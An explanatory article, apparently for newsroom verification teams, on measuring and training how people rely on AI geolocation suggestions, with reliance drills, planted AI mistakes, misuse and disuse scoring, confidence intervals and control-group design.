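Danry told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn. The study offers some support for this. Guiding questions from the chatbot correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the discussion (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new fakes afterwards (0.29). Giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy in the tests before AI use (−0.31).

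These correlations can't show that questions caused the learning, because the researchers didn't assign some participants to a chatbot that asked questions and others to one that gave answers. The chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well. The researchers also examined up to 21 conversational strategies at three stages, and with that many comparisons a few would look significant by chance. The result for guiding questions after AI use only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047). Some kinds of question went with worse results. For example, people whom the chatbot asked about their confidence did worse on new fakes afterwards (−0.42).

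*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) reports an experiment on a related approach, in which people and an AI discuss their disagreements. This reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, even compared with a version in which people stated their own view before seeing the AI's advice and explanation. The improvement came while people were using the system, so it doesn't show that they learned anything lasting. A newsroom could still tell a chatbot to ask about the photo before naming a place, but should treat this as an experiment.

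### A drill with known locations

A drill can provide practice and measure its effect. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether people catch them, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. They didn't test the idea but suggest a trial with about 150 medical students. One group would work without AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would also get feedback on one or two planted mistakes.

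For a geolocation drill, a newsroom could collect photos that staff have taken but never posted online, and record the true coordinates separately. The organiser would remove metadata and any revealing file names. Colleagues who aren't taking part in the drill should first try to locate the photos without AI, because a wrong AI suggestion is a fair test only if a verifier could have done better without it.

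The organiser would then run the photos through the newsroom's usual tools and save the answers. Real mistakes are better than invented ones, because they are the kind verifiers will meet at work. A set of 40 photos might look like this:

| Suggestion | Photos | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct place | 28 | Accepting good suggestions |
| Similar town nearby | 4 | Catching near misses |
| Right town, wrong street | 3 | Matching the exact spot |
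| List without the right town | 2 | Looking beyond the list |
| Place from a false caption | 2 | Not counting the caption twice |
| Wrong country | 1 | Noticing obvious conflicts |

Verifiers would have their usual maps and search tools and a realistic time limit. They should know that some of the AI's suggestions are wrong, but not how many. For each photo, they would accept or reject the suggestion, give the most precise location they can support, and note the evidence that decided their answer. They could also answer that they can't determine the location.

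A radiology study with the same proportion of wrong suggestions found large effects. Dratsch and colleagues first showed readers ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 mammograms, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

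The newsroom needs separate photos for practice and testing. After each practice photo, verifiers should see the true location and the feature that revealed the mistake. They should get no feedback on a test until the end, because earlier feedback would train them during the test.

Hunter and colleagues warn that planted mistakes can make staff anxious or push them toward unmonitored AI tools. They recommend debriefing staff on where the AI is useful as well as where it fails, and using a separate training environment when a mistake could cause serious harm. A newsroom should never plant false locations in a live story.

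### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Suppose a verifier takes a 40-photo test before training and another with different photos afterwards. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 12) | 6 | 3 |
| Misuse rate | 50% | 25% |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 28) | 2 | 7 |
| Disuse rate | 7% | 25% |
| Suggestions judged correctly (of 40) | 32 | 30 |

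After training, the verifier accepts half as many wrong suggestions but rejects five more right ones, so the total number of mistakes rises from 8 to 10. An editor who counted only the wrong suggestions accepted would miss this increase. The verifier may have become more suspicious of every suggestion without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

The training could still be worthwhile. It prevented three wrong acceptances but caused five wrong rejections, so it does more good than harm if accepting a wrong location is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Many newsrooms would put the ratio much higher.

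At these misuse and disuse rates, training reduces total mistakes only if more than about 42% of the tool's suggestions are wrong. Training would therefore help with exact locations, which the tools often miss, but could increase mistakes when a verifier only needs the country.

The newsroom should also score whether the final locations are correct. A verifier might rightly reject the tool's suggestion of Scheveningen but then choose Zandvoort, which is also wrong. Another might reject a correct suggestion but reach the same location an hour later, in which case the mistake only delayed the work.

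### Why one good score proves little

Accepting 3 of 12 wrong suggestions gives a misuse rate of 25%, but 12 photos are too few to measure one person's rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 57%. For the earlier score of 6 out of 12, it runs from about 21% to 79%. Even if the verifier's true rate had stayed at 50%, they would accept three or fewer wrong suggestions about 7% of the time.

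Combining results from many verifiers makes the estimated misuse rate more precise. Twenty people would give 240 answers to wrong suggestions, and a 25% misuse rate would then have an interval of roughly 20% to 31%. The true interval would be wider, because answers from the same person tend to be alike and everyone sees the same 12 wrong suggestions. The breakdown by type of mistake is useful only for groups, since each person sees only one suggestion that places the photo in the wrong country.

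A larger group still wouldn't show that training caused the improvement. The second set of photos might be easier, or verifiers might have learned from the first test to expect planted mistakes. If the newsroom trained only the people with the worst scores, many would do better the second time because they had been unlucky the first time.

A control group deals with these problems. The newsroom would randomly choose who gets the training first, while the others take both tests and spend the same time on ordinary geolocation exercises. Half of each group would start with one set of photos and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't favour either group. If trained verifiers went from accepting 6 wrong suggestions to 3, and the control group went from 6 to 4, practice on wrong suggestions could explain only one of the three avoided mistakes.

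Both groups should also locate some photos without AI. Those results would show whether training improved geolocation itself or only changed how people respond to AI suggestions. They would also reveal any loss of unaided skill. The MIT study had no control group, so it could not separate such a loss from other causes.

A test on the day of the course can't show whether the effect lasts. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students' trust in the aid dropped after the early failure, then partly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses. Verifiers may relax in the same way after weeks of good suggestions. The newsroom should therefore retest both groups after one month and again after three, with new photos and no refresher beforehand, and delay training the control group until after the second retest. It should also run a new test when the AI tool changes, because verifiers who learned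 to spot the old model's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.
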